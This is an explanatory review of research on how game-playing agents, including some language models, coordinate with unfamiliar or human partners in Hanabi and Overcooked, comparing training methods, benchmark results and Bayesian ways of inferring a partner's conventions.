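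They tested this in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives and switched off the check that normally rejects imagined hands contradicting the hints. Without the check, the original network produced a valid hand only about 83% of the time, while the improved one did so more than 99.5% of the time. With the improved network, Level 1's score with agents from other runs rose from 16.71 to 21.15. With the check on, it rose only from 20.17 to 21.05, so the check had been preventing most of the score loss caused by the original network.

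The second remedy lets the agent practise with a different partner, which would ordinarily teach it that partner's conventions. Here, the real games determine only which positions the agent sees, and its learning targets still come from imagined hands. The agent can therefore get used to the situations a partner creates without learning to trust that partner's signals.

In standard Hanabi, this raised level 5's cross-play score from 23.99 to 24.24, and broader training for the belief network raised it to 24.30. The gains with unrelated partners were modest. After learning from 3,200 games played by the partner that favours rank hints, an off-belief agent averaged 15.66 points with it, up from 14.47. The same procedure with a human proxy raised the score from 16.19 to 16.64. Each of these two gains is only about one and a half times its standard error, so either could be due to chance. The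 researchers describe both methods as rough approximations.

The effect on lost games was clearer. The off-belief agent caused the loss of the last life in 25% fewer games with the rank-hint partner and 29% fewer with the human proxy. But the proxy caused about nine in ten of the losses in its games, before and after this training. Some of these may have been its own mistakes, since networks that imitate people sometimes lose all their lives even when playing with copies of themselves. In others, it may have inferred too much from the off-belief agent's hints, as people did with Outer, and giving the agent better beliefs cannot prevent that.

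## Does it help to learn from varied partners, human games or written conventions?

All three can help, but each has limits. Training with varied partners helps a lot in Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen, but much less in Hanabi. Human games help most when they are used to build an imitation of people for the agent to practise with, and least when the agent just copies human play. Written conventions work well if both partners know them. In a 2025 test that paired agents with human-like Hanabi partners to compare these approaches, off-belief learning, which uses none of the three, got the best two-player score.

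### Training with a population of partners

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, has three steps:

1. Train several self-play teams from different random seeds.
2. Save a copy of each agent at several points in its training. These copies, called checkpoints, range from near-beginners to finished players.
3. Freeze the checkpoints and train a new agent with them, picking its partner at random.

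The new agent learns a best response to the pool $\mathcal{P}$, which is the policy with the highest average score across the pool's members:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right]$$

Bob's partners differ in convention because they come from different seeds, and in skill because they come from different checkpoints. An early checkpoint of Alice might hint cards whether or not they are playable and ignore most of Bob's hints. Bob therefore practices with bad hints and with the positions that follow a misplay, both of which are rare in self-play, without anyone first having to write a model of human error.

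Weak partners also change how much Bob should trust a hint. In the earlier example, a card is playable with probability 0.25, and a misplay loses three times what a success gains. Suppose three quarters of the pool hint the card only when it is playable, and the remaining quarter, the weak checkpoints, always hint it. The average error rate across the pool is then 0.25, above the 0.11 at which Bob should stop playing hinted cards. He should therefore wait unless he has seen enough of this partner to know which kind it is.

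A weak checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for a person who makes mistakes. It errs throughout the game, so it resembles a beginner more than a good player who slips once. Its errors also come from incomplete training, and may be nothing like human mistakes such as forgetting what a hint implied.

### Making partners differ on purpose

Different random seeds don't guarantee enough variety. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. The agents can divide the four goals in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to only 236.

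State blocking creates variety by making some situations costly for the training partners. The program picks a state $\tilde s$, such as one in which a cook stands at a particular spot, and subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ from the partner's reward $r$ if the next state $s'$ is the blocked one:

$$\tilde r = r - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[s' = \tilde s]$$

In practice, states close to the blocked one also carry a penalty, which shrinks with distance. To keep scoring, the partner has to do the task another way, such as by walking round the counter in the other direction. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless. The program therefore estimates how much each block lowers the expected reward, and gradually stops choosing the blocks that lower it most.

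The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners. It receives the ordinary reward and no information about which state is blocked. In the four-goal task, agents trained this way scored 957 when paired with agents from other runs. The table shows their results in Overcooked.

| Kitchen | Self-play: with a copy | Self-play: with other runs | Fictitious Co-Play: with other runs | State blocking: with other runs |
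|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play helps in every kitchen, and state blocking helps more. In Counter Circuit, removing the blocked partners cut the score with partners from other runs from 168 to 38, so the gain depends on them. Removing the copies cut it to 69, which suggests an agent also needs practice with a partner that plays well.

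Kang and colleagues tuned their method's settings separately for each task, which may have inflated its scores. The self-play baseline also varies between studies. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents from different runs averaged 10 in their study but 138 in Gessler and colleagues' study of varied starting positions. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same kitchen.

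State blocking also worked with people. In a test with 40 participants, agents trained with it scored highest in all five kitchens and collided with their human partners least often per delivered dish.

Training can vary the kitchen as well as the partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a pool of agents across many computer-generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late checkpoints, and then trained a new agent with that pool. The agents in the pool still had different habits. For example, when a cook held an onion just below a pot, some usually moved left and others up to the pot.

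In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at the same goal, agents trained by ordinary Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new places. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions could handle new positions, but scored only about half as much as the new method when the partner was also new. Zhang and colleagues then tested six methods with 73 people in two kitchens. Their agent scored highest and participants found it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in either kitchen. Part of its success came from an extra training task, predicting the next state of the game, which requires the network to anticipate its partner's move. Without that task, scores with agents from other runs were clearly lower.

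Training with varied partners can't help much if unfamiliar partners don't hurt performance. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) used a task in which observers spot moving targets and drones chase them. Its method draws each teammate at random from three policies, each trained with a different learning algorithm. With an unfamiliar teammate trained by a fourth algorithm, agents trained this way averaged 174.5, compared with 129.4 for ordinary self-play, but results varied so much between games that the difference was not statistically significant.

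LeRoy and Kolb conclude that self-play already generalizes to new teammates in this task. The better evidence is that self-play agents averaged 125.1 with their usual teammates, about the same as with the new one, so there was no loss for the rotation to fix. The rotation also took three times as many training steps in total.

These methods don't carry over easily to Hanabi, where the main difficulty is that a new partner may follow a different convention. Blocking a state might change which cards a team plays first without changing what its hints mean. A pool for Hanabi would need partners with different conventions, such as the agent Hu and colleagues trained to favour colour hints.

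### A Hanabi agent that reads text

R3D2, the self-play agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, gets good results with new partners in a different way, by reading a written description of the position and of each possible action. Swapping red and blue changes only a few words of this text, but it changes many digits in the long string of ones and zeros that most Hanabi agents receive. The paper suggests that using text helps the agent treat interchangeable colours alike, which Other-Play achieves by relabelling them.

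A version that read the position as text but chose from a fixed list of numbered actions did consistently worse with agents from other runs, so text input alone was not enough.

Because the descriptions look much the same for any number of players, one agent can train on a mix of games with two to five players. When paired with agents trained by other methods, this agent did better than versions trained on a single team size. The paper's explanation is that its training included more varied strategies. If so, a designer can get some of the benefit of varied partners by varying the game, without building a pool of partners.

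### Three ways to use human games

The simplest way to use human games is cloning, also called behavioural cloning. A network learns to predict a person's next move from the game so far. It then plays the move it predicts as most likely.

Cloning needs a lot of data. Dizdarević and colleagues trained clones on a small sample of two-player games that predicted 46% of people's moves. Clones trained on about 100,000 games predicted 67%. A wrong prediction is often harmless because several moves may be reasonable. But a two-player game lasts about 65 turns and ends at the third misplay, so a small chance of a bad play on each turn is enough to lose many games.

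A second method trains a best response to the clone. Carroll and colleagues introduced it for Overcooked in their 2019 paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The clone acts as a fixed partner while the new agent learns by trial and error which actions score well with it. In the Hanabi version, the agent starts by playing with a copy of itself, which the clone gradually replaces. The agent can play differently from a person as long as it learns what a person's hints usually mean and how a person is likely to respond.

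The third method starts from the clone and improves it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The training loss to be minimized is

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{RL}} + w\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the clone's. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two. Dizdarević and colleagues used values of $w$ from 0.1 to 0.3 for the human proxies in their challenge.

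When $w$ was set to zero, agents that started from the same clones soon played badly even with copies of themselves. Their scores then recovered slowly, but they coordinated much less well with the proxies. Starting from human play therefore isn't enough to keep an agent's conventions human.

### Telling people what the agent was taught

A designer can also choose a convention, write it down and train the agent to follow it. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, did this with short English instructions, such as to play the cards whose colour, or in another version whose rank, the agent's partner names.

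The researchers gave the instruction to GPT-3.5, a language model, and described the partner's last action. They then asked about each possible kind of response, for example whether the agent should play its first card. The yes-or-no answers became a set of probabilities, $p_{\text{LLM}}$, that favour the responses the instruction calls for. During training, the agent chose the action with the highest value of

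$$Q(a \mid \tau^i) + w \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid \tau^i)$$

The first term is the expected score, and the second pushes the agent to follow the instruction. The language model was given only the last action, so it could not have played Hanabi well by itself. It only had to favour one convention over others that work equally well. The researchers reduced $w$ during training, and the finished agents averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 23.96 for an agent trained without an instruction.

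Ten people then each played one game with the uninstructed agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The last column can be calculated from the other two because lost games score zero.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
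| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Reading the instruction helped mainly by preventing lost games, since teams that survived scored about 20 points in every condition. Ten games per condition is a small sample, but the difference between the last two rows is large. It suggests that training an agent on a simple human convention does little for partners who don't know the agent uses one. The agent still makes the perfect-teammate assumption, and the instruction helps the person play as the agent assumes they will.

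However, the instruction has to influence the agent's training. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's probabilities to an agent that had already finished training, the agent's self-play score fell, and it coordinated little better with the instructed agents.

### Conventions that each player must join

In *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024) added human conventions to the moves an agent can choose from. Each convention has one or more steps, each with a condition and an action. In a two-step example from a small version of the game, Alice first names the rank of a playable card in Bob's hand. That card now meets the condition for the second step, so Bob's options include "play the card whose rank your partner named".

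Bob can take that option to continue the convention, or abandon it and make any ordinary move if he sees something better to do. Alice doesn't announce which convention she has started, so Bob still relies on what he can observe.

Because Bob chooses whether to opt in, he can ignore a mistaken hint, but he has no particular reason to. If Alice names a rank by accident, the condition for the second step is met just as it would be after a deliberate hint. Bob then decides whether to make the move based on the value he learned for it while playing with partners who used the same list. Bredell and colleagues did not test mistakes or partners with a different list.

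The researchers added the conventions to Rainbow and trained it for tens of millions of steps instead of the billions that many Hanabi agents need. Two-player agents averaged 20.65 points with copies of themselves and 17.02 with an agent from another run. In five-player games, the averages were 19.05 and 17.69. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the best-performing combinations from ten runs.

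The improvement over ordinary Rainbow is hard to judge. Bredell and colleagues give Rainbow's two-player cross-play score as 2.91, citing Bard and colleagues. But the main pairing test in that earlier study included only one Rainbow agent, so the score may come from games between Rainbow and a different kind of agent. Canaan and colleagues found that separately trained Rainbow agents averaged 18 to 19 points with each other, more than the new agents scored.

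Most of the conventions in these tests had only one or two steps. The finesse was available only in games with three or more players. The agents chose a convention over an ordinary move about 70% of the time, but they struggled to learn some of them. The researchers attribute this to Rainbow's lack of memory, since it can't easily connect a convention with a benefit that arrives many turns later.

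### Language models that read the rules

A language model can read a convention without any training on Hanabi, but early models played very badly. According to *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, GPT-4 could not get beyond three or four points, while the later o3-mini did much better.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally scored above 13 points, and the others scored below 10. The best averaged 15 to 18. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so these scores would be lower under the standard rules.

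The researchers also varied the prompt. A basic version described the position, and a fuller one added general Hanabi strategy, a list of what each card could still be, and instructions to work out probabilities. The fuller prompt helped most of the reasoning models but lowered the scores of all but one of the other models, which suggests that written advice helps only models that can apply it.

A third version left out the lists and made each model keep its own notes from turn to turn. Compared with the fuller prompt, average scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and by about 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conventions depend on knowing what a partner knows, so a model that loses track of its partner's knowledge will misread hints even if it has learned the rules perfectly.

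Mixed teams did not collapse as mixed teams of trained agents often do. In the note-keeping version, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues tested only this combination. The two models may work well together because both learned from similar human writing, or because both interpret hints fairly literally and so have few conventions that could conflict.

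Language models can also make the perfect-teammate assumption. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small game with three colours, three ranks and one life. A yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT 5.2 held a second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and a newly drawn red 1, which was playable. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint of rank 1, which applied to both cards. Its plan relied on GPT 5.2 playing only the red card because that was the only one newly hinted.

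Many human players follow a convention of not hinting cards the team no longer needs. GPT 5.2 reasoned that a cooperative partner "would not hint cards that are already played" and concluded that both hinted cards were playable. It played the older one, the yellow 1, and the team lost its only life. The team still had a hint token, so GPT 5.2 could have given a hint instead of risking the game on that inference.

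These studies used models from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Better reasoning should reduce errors in tracking the game, but it won't reveal which convention an unfamiliar partner uses. The mistake over the yellow 1, for example, came from sound reasoning based on a false assumption.

### Comparing the methods

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues launched in 2025, tests Hanabi agents with proxies for human players. The proxies are the hanab.live imitation networks described earlier, after further training. Two are for two-player games and two are for three-player games.

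The proxies resemble the people they imitate. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in games outside their training data. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token available, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%.

The organisers keep the proxies on a server so that entrants can't tune their agents to the proxies. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. Entrants may train on a released sample of 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The table shows the first two-player results, from 2025. The last column measures how badly each agent predicted people's moves, so lower is better.

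| Method | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Reinforcement learning close to human play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – |
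| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 | 0 | – |
| Cloning | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

For comparison, the proxies average 22.76 with copies of themselves.

The clone predicted people's actions most accurately but scored lowest when playing with their proxies. The best response to a clone had the second-highest score, although its predictions were the second worst. These results suggest that an agent doesn't need to act like a person to be a good partner for one.

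The agent probably learns so much from such a poor player because the clone's hints follow human conventions often enough for the agent to learn what they mean, even though the clone's own plays lose most games. The clone's errors may even help, since they give the agent practice with a partner that shares the convention but doesn't always follow it. The penalty for drifting from human play, however, ties an agent to the clone's weaknesses as well as its conventions. That would explain why the penalty worked so much less well with the small sample than with the huge collection used to build the proxies.

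More data also improves the best response. When its training partner was a clone trained on the full collection, it averaged 22.59 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies scored with themselves. But the proxies were developed from clones trained on the same games, so this agent had in effect practised with partners similar to those it was tested with.

Fictitious Co-Play beat self-play by about four points but fell far short of its success in Overcooked. Its pool contained 144 checkpoints, four from each of 36 training runs. A single convention that gives each colour a special meaning can have 120 variants, so 36 runs would cover less than a third of them. There is also no reason to expect that any of these runs found the conventions people use. The researchers trained only one agent this way because of the cost, so another pool or seed might do somewhat better.

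Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play have almost the same mean score, but Other-Play's median is three points higher. Other-Play tends to either cooperate well or fail badly. Half of its games scored at least 19 points so, given its mean, the other half must have averaged less than 9.

Written conventions nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's average, but it still lost all three lives in at least half of its games. The games it survived must therefore have averaged about 20 points or more, close to the best agents' scores. Lost games were the main problem, as they were for the people who read an instruction. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each condition, so its averages are less precise than the others.

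The three-player results differ, so success with one partner doesn't guarantee success with two. The organisers had no three-player version of off-belief learning to test. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 14.62 points and scored 14.38 without the written conventions, so the conventions made little or no difference. Reinforcement learning close to human play scored 14.03, which is too close to DeepSeek-R1's score to separate them after 100 games. The best response to a clone fell to 11.89, and Fictitious Co-Play scored 11.55.

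### What the human proxies cannot test

All the games used to build the proxies come from players who follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of techniques that the hanab.live community teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues note that players combine these techniques differently, so the proxies don't represent a single strategy. But testing with them can't show how well an agent would play with people who learned another system, such as *Referential Sieve*, or none.

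The winner, level 4 of off-belief learning, averaged 21.04 with these proxies but only 16.76 with the proxy that Hu and colleagues trained on games from Board Game Arena. The older proxy also scored nearly two points less with a copy of itself, but that accounts for less than half of the difference. Off-belief learning also did far better with a partner that favours colour hints than with one that favours rank hints. Its high score in the challenge may be partly due to a lucky match between its conventions and those of hanab.live.

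The proxies also favour agents that learn from the released games, because both come from the hanab.live community. A best response to hanab.live players might do much worse with people from elsewhere. Off-belief learning did not have this advantage, which makes its first place more impressive.

The proxies are also poor tests of how an agent copes with mistakes. The two-player games they learned from averaged 23.09 points, and no game in the full collection scored zero, so the collection seems to leave out games that ended on a third misplay. Reinforcement learning then removed many of the errors the clones still made. The challenge therefore mostly tests whether an agent and its partner understand each other's conventions, and an agent that trusts every hint completely could still score well.

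The proxies also cannot show how people respond to a strange partner. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that a proxy adjusts to unexpected moves because its network takes the whole history of the game into account. But it learned from games between people who shared conventions, and then from games with copies of itself, and neither would have taught it what a person does after realizing that a partner plays by different rules. A proxy also does not carry what it learns in one game into the next, as people can.

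## Can an agent detect a deviating partner during play and adapt?

An agent can detect a deviating partner by starting with several hypotheses about that partner and updating them after every action. This is risky in Hanabi because the clearest evidence is a misplay, and the third misplay ends the game. Agents that work out what kind of partner they have often do much better with unfamiliar partners, but most tests have used partners that never make mistakes or change how they play.

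### Keeping several hypotheses

Researchers call each hypothesis a type, which is a complete rule for how a partner might act. In the general method that *E-HBA* (2019) describes, the agent gives each type $\theta$ a prior probability $P(\theta)$. After $t$ steps, the probability of each type is

$$P(\theta \mid H^t) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(a^\tau \mid H^\tau, \theta)$$

Here $a^\tau$ is the partner's action at step $\tau$, and $H^\tau$ is everything that happened before it. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average payoff across the types, weighted by their probabilities, so it never has to decide which type is correct. If Bob can't tell whether "red" refers to his red card or to the card on its left, he can give a hint of his own and leave both cards alone for now.

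In Hanabi, Bob is uncertain about both Alice's type and his own hand $h$, so he needs a joint belief:

$$P(h, \theta \mid a) \propto P(h)\,P(\theta)\,\pi(a \mid h, \theta)$$

When he misplays a card, he sees what it was and learns something about Alice's type, which changes how he should read her other hints.

A single zero in the product eliminates a type for good, as it did Bob's red 3 earlier. Each type therefore needs a positive error rate, so that it gives every legal action some probability. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) discusses a related theorem by Kalai and Lehrer. Under the theorem, a player's predictions eventually become accurate if the player's beliefs give positive probability to everything that can really happen, but a Hanabi game may end long before then.

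### What two misplays reveal

Suppose Bob is 90% sure that Alice follows his convention. If she does, a card she hints fails 5.7% of the time, as in the earlier single-hint example with an error rate of 0.02. If she doesn't, her hint gives no information about whether the card is playable, and the card fails 75% of the time. The table shows what Bob should believe after each misplay. As before, a success gains one point and a misplay loses three.

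| Misplays so far | Probability that Alice follows the convention | Chance that the next hinted card fails | Average gain from playing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 13% | +0.49 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | −0.87 |
| 2 | 5% | 72% | −1.86 |

One misplay is a weak reason to stop trusting Alice. In 1,000 first plays, partners who follow the convention would cause about 51 misplays and partners who don't would cause about 75, so about 40% of these misplays come from partners who follow it. If Bob plays ten hinted cards in a game, a partner who follows the convention will cause at least one misplay in 44% of games. An agent that abandoned its partner after any misplay would lose the benefit of the convention in all of those games.

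Bob should still stop playing hinted cards for a while, because playing them is worthwhile only when he is at least 72% sure that Alice is following the convention. One successful play would bring his confidence back to 72%, and a second would raise it to 91%. Because he keeps some trust in Alice, he can return to the convention if new evidence supports it. If he had assumed an error rate of zero, his confidence would have dropped from 90% to zero at the first misplay.

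After the second misplay, Bob is 95% sure that Alice doesn't follow the convention, but the team has only one life left. The danger is also greater than the table's last figure suggests. If the team has scored 15 points and would lose them all with another misplay, playing the next hinted card lowers the score by more than 10 points on average.

The starting probability matters as much as the misplays. According to Mirsky and colleagues, type-based methods commonly give every type the same prior. With two types, Bob would start at 50% and drop to 7% after one misplay. If he started at 99%, he would still be at 88% after one misplay and should keep playing hinted cards. Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments that priors can significantly affect long-term payoffs. A prior near 99% might be reasonable on a site where most players learn from the same guide, but it would be too risky among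 strangers.

Bob can also look for evidence without losing a life. When he hints a card to Alice, he can see whether she plays it. In a three-player game, he can see Carol's hand, so he knows at once whether Alice's hints to Carol point at playable cards. He can also hold a hinted card until a second hint identifies it, then check whether it was playable when Alice first pointed at it. This takes the team time and may use up a hint token.

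### Is it a slip or a different convention?

A slip and a foreign convention can produce the same hint and the same misplay, but a foreign convention links the hint to another fact about the cards. In the *Referential Sieve* deal, Alice says "red" because the card to the left of the red 3 is playable. If she had slipped, that card would be only as likely to be playable as any other.

Suppose everyone who doesn't follow Bob's convention plays *Referential Sieve*. After the first misplay, Bob puts the probability that Alice follows his convention at 41%. He then learns from later hints what the card on the left was. The probability falls to about 15% if that card was playable and returns to 90% if it wasn't. Bob can therefore find out, without risking a life, whether the misplay was probably a slip or a sign of the other convention. He can do this only because he is considering a specific alternative,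 since the hypothesis that Alice is "doing something else" doesn't imply anything about the card on the left.

A list of types can also omit the right one. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that Bayesian probabilities rank the types against each other but can't show whether any of them is correct. If Alice follows some third system, Bob may become almost certain of whichever wrong type fits slightly better. In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) describe a statistical test that checks during play whether the partner's actions are plausible under the assumed policy. An agent that keeps rejecting the policy can switch to a cautious default. The paper's example is the plan with the best worst-case outcome, which is useless in Hanabi because every plan's worst-case score is about zero. Reading hints literally would be a better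 default there.

The product formula assumes that a partner's type stays the same throughout the game, so old evidence never loses its weight and Bob is slow to notice if Alice changes. After ten successful plays, he would need six misplays in a row before he thought she had probably stopped following the convention, but the team has only three lives. A simple remedy is for Bob to assume a small chance that Alice changes before each hint. If that chance is 2%, a long run of successes raises his confidence that she is following the convention to only about 97%. One misplay then lowers it to 73%, and a second lowers it to 16%.

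*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) studies how a robot can detect a change in its partner's behaviour. The two share a workspace, and the partner may switch behaviour once, at an unknown time. The robot estimates the partner's type, the probability that a switch is happening now, and the partner's next action. A detection counts only if it comes close to the true moment of the switch. The paper also judges detectors by their worst performance across operating conditions, because a detector that performs well on average can still miss a switch that causes a collision.

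### Choosing among responses trained in advance

*On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts, 2022) applied the Bayesian approach to two-player Hanabi. Its agent has a pool of seven policies: two from separate runs of one learning algorithm, a Rainbow agent and four rule-based programs. On each turn, the agent samples a hand that would explain the partner's action under its current guess about the partner, then a policy that would explain the action given that hand. It plays the policy it has sampled most often so far, on the assumption that most partners do best with a copy of themselves.

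The table averages the results over the seven partners. In the last column, the researchers removed the partner's own policy from the agent's pool.

| How the agent chooses a policy | Partner's policy in the pool | Partner's policy removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| By inference during the game | 18.1 | 11.6 |
| The same, after one earlier game | – | 13.5 |
| The same, after four earlier games | – | 14.4 |
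| Best policy in the pool from the start | 19.9 | 15.6 |

Inference more than doubled the score when the partner's policy was in the pool, and nearly doubled it when the policy was not. The agent also did better than a single policy trained as a best response to all seven partners.

An agent that has to infer the best policy scores about two points lower than one that starts with it in the easier test, and about four points lower in the harder one. Part of this gap arises because the agent is still learning while it plays. In many of the games that scored zero in the harder test, the agent had settled on the best available policy by the end. The team may have lost most of its lives before the agent found that policy, although even the best match sometimes loses. The agent loses fewer points to learning when it plays with the same partner again, because it can start with the policy it settled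 on earlier.

All seven partners followed fixed policies, so the method is untested with partners who change theirs. It also looks vulnerable to a partner's mistakes. To speed up the search, it deletes any policy under which the partner's latest action has a probability near zero. If Alice names the wrong colour once, the agent could delete her true policy and have no way to restore it. Assuming a small error rate in every policy would prevent this, but the agent would take longer to discard the wrong ones.

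Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also select from prepared responses, but theirs suit groups of similar partners:

1. They train ten partners for a kitchen in Overcooked, with random extra rewards that encourage different habits.
2. They group partners that score well together, and train one response for each group.
3. For each group, a network learns to predict a partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. One more network learns from all the groups together.
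4. During play, the agent finds the group whose predictions come closest to those of the general network, and uses the response for that group. It can change its choice at every time step.

With ten new partners, the method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the agent could see everything, and in all seven when its view was limited. Ni and colleagues argue that a single agent trained with every partner tends to settle on one compromise policy and stop adapting.

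Results from a small signalling game support this. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number or declines. The single best response fell behind as the number of training partners grew, while selection kept working. But Bob sees the true number after each of the game's 16 rounds, so he can learn Alice's code without risking a wrong guess, which Hanabi doesn't allow.

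The new partners in these tests kept the same policy throughout. The prediction networks' training labels also rest on the assumption that partners don't change their minds mid-action or do the wrong thing by accident. Ni and colleagues tried basing the choice only on recent behaviour and found that a longer memory generally worked better, as we should expect when partners never change. If a partner switches policy halfway through, a long memory could keep the agent using its old response.

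### What the partner can do and what it intends

Bob may also misjudge a partner who is willing but unable to act. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates its partner's capabilities, such as whether the partner can handle plates. After each task, it samples 500 possible lists of capabilities, simulates how the team would have behaved under each, and keeps the lists whose simulated behavior is close to what the team actually did.

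In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the robot's estimates of what its partner could do were almost perfect after five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% with one kind of partner, and to below 5% with another. In Overcooked, the agent still misjudged 18% to 20% of capabilities after five tasks. It assigned fewer impossible actions, but two of the three partner types corrected it about as often as before. Several plans worked equally well, and the agent couldn't tell from the partner's capabilities which one the partner would choose. Similarly, an agent that knows Alice is a competent Hanabi player still doesn't know her convention.

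The original method expects perfect behaviour and compares a person's actions with a single plan. On recordings of 15 people playing 225 games of Overcooked, it rejected almost every list, including correct ones. A second version accepts a list if any of up to 50 plans is close enough to the person's actions.

| Partner's limitation | Capabilities misjudged: one plan | Capabilities misjudged: many plans |
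|---|---|---|
| Cannot handle vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| Cannot cut or deliver | 75% | 39% |
| Cannot handle plates or deliver | 46% | 27% |

The single plan did little or no better than random guessing, which would misjudge half. The wider comparison has much the same effect as assuming a positive error rate, because an unexpected action no longer rules out the correct estimate. The recordings presumably contain slips, but the study doesn't separate them from unusual strategies or test whether the better estimates would have helped the agent play with these people. Tisnikar and colleagues report that their method adapts when a simulated partner's capabilities change over time. But it updates only after a task is completed, which is too late to respond to a change during that task.

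Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, deal with partners who move out of view. Their agent plays a cooperative cooking game and sees only a small area around itself. One network estimates where the partner is, and another separately predicts the partner's immediate actions and longer-term habits. Both networks learn from what the partner actually did during training, but in play the agent has only its own observations.

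With 12 new partners, the agent averaged 249 in an open kitchen, compared with 166 for the best rival method. Without the two networks, it averaged 182. Turning off the networks' output lowered its score most with the partners who spent the most time out of view. In a kitchen where the players depend on each other for every dish, the agent scored 25.4 and the best rival scored 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. In a separate study, 66 people scored highest with this agent and ranked it first most often.

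An agent that predicts its partner's immediate actions separately from their lasting habits might be better able to recognize a slip, since a slip should affect only the prediction of immediate actions. Yang and colleagues did not test this. Their 12 partners were fixed policies. People may slip or change their approach, but the main study didn't measure how the agent responded when they did.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) ran the most direct test with an unreliable partner, using agents that do not infer anything about the partner. It steadily increased the noise in the partner's behaviour in Overcooked, with 200 test runs at each level. Agents trained with its method kept their performance as the noise rose. A robust policy may be enough if errors are random and there is no convention to identify, but it would not help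 Bob work out how to reinterpret Alice's hints.

### Learning a new partner from scratch

If no prepared response fits, an agent can continue training with its new partner. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured how long this takes in Hanabi. If an agent scores $C_t$ in game $t$, and the best possible score is $C^*$, its adaptation regret after $T$ games is

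$$R_T = T\,C^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\right]$$

With $C^* = 25$, an agent that averages 5 points for its first 1,000 games builds up a regret of 20,000. Both a poor start and slow improvement therefore increase regret.

Self-play, Other-Play and off-belief agents continued training with groups of five partners. Adapting to a partner trained by a different method took millions of games. With the most varied group, an ordinary self-play agent was ahead of the off-belief agent after 20,000 games (almost three years of play at 20 games a day) and fell behind only after about 200,000. Self-play agents also ended up with higher scores than the versions trained with Other-Play. Training an agent to avoid arbitrary conventions evidently doesn't teach it to learn a new partner's conventions quickly.

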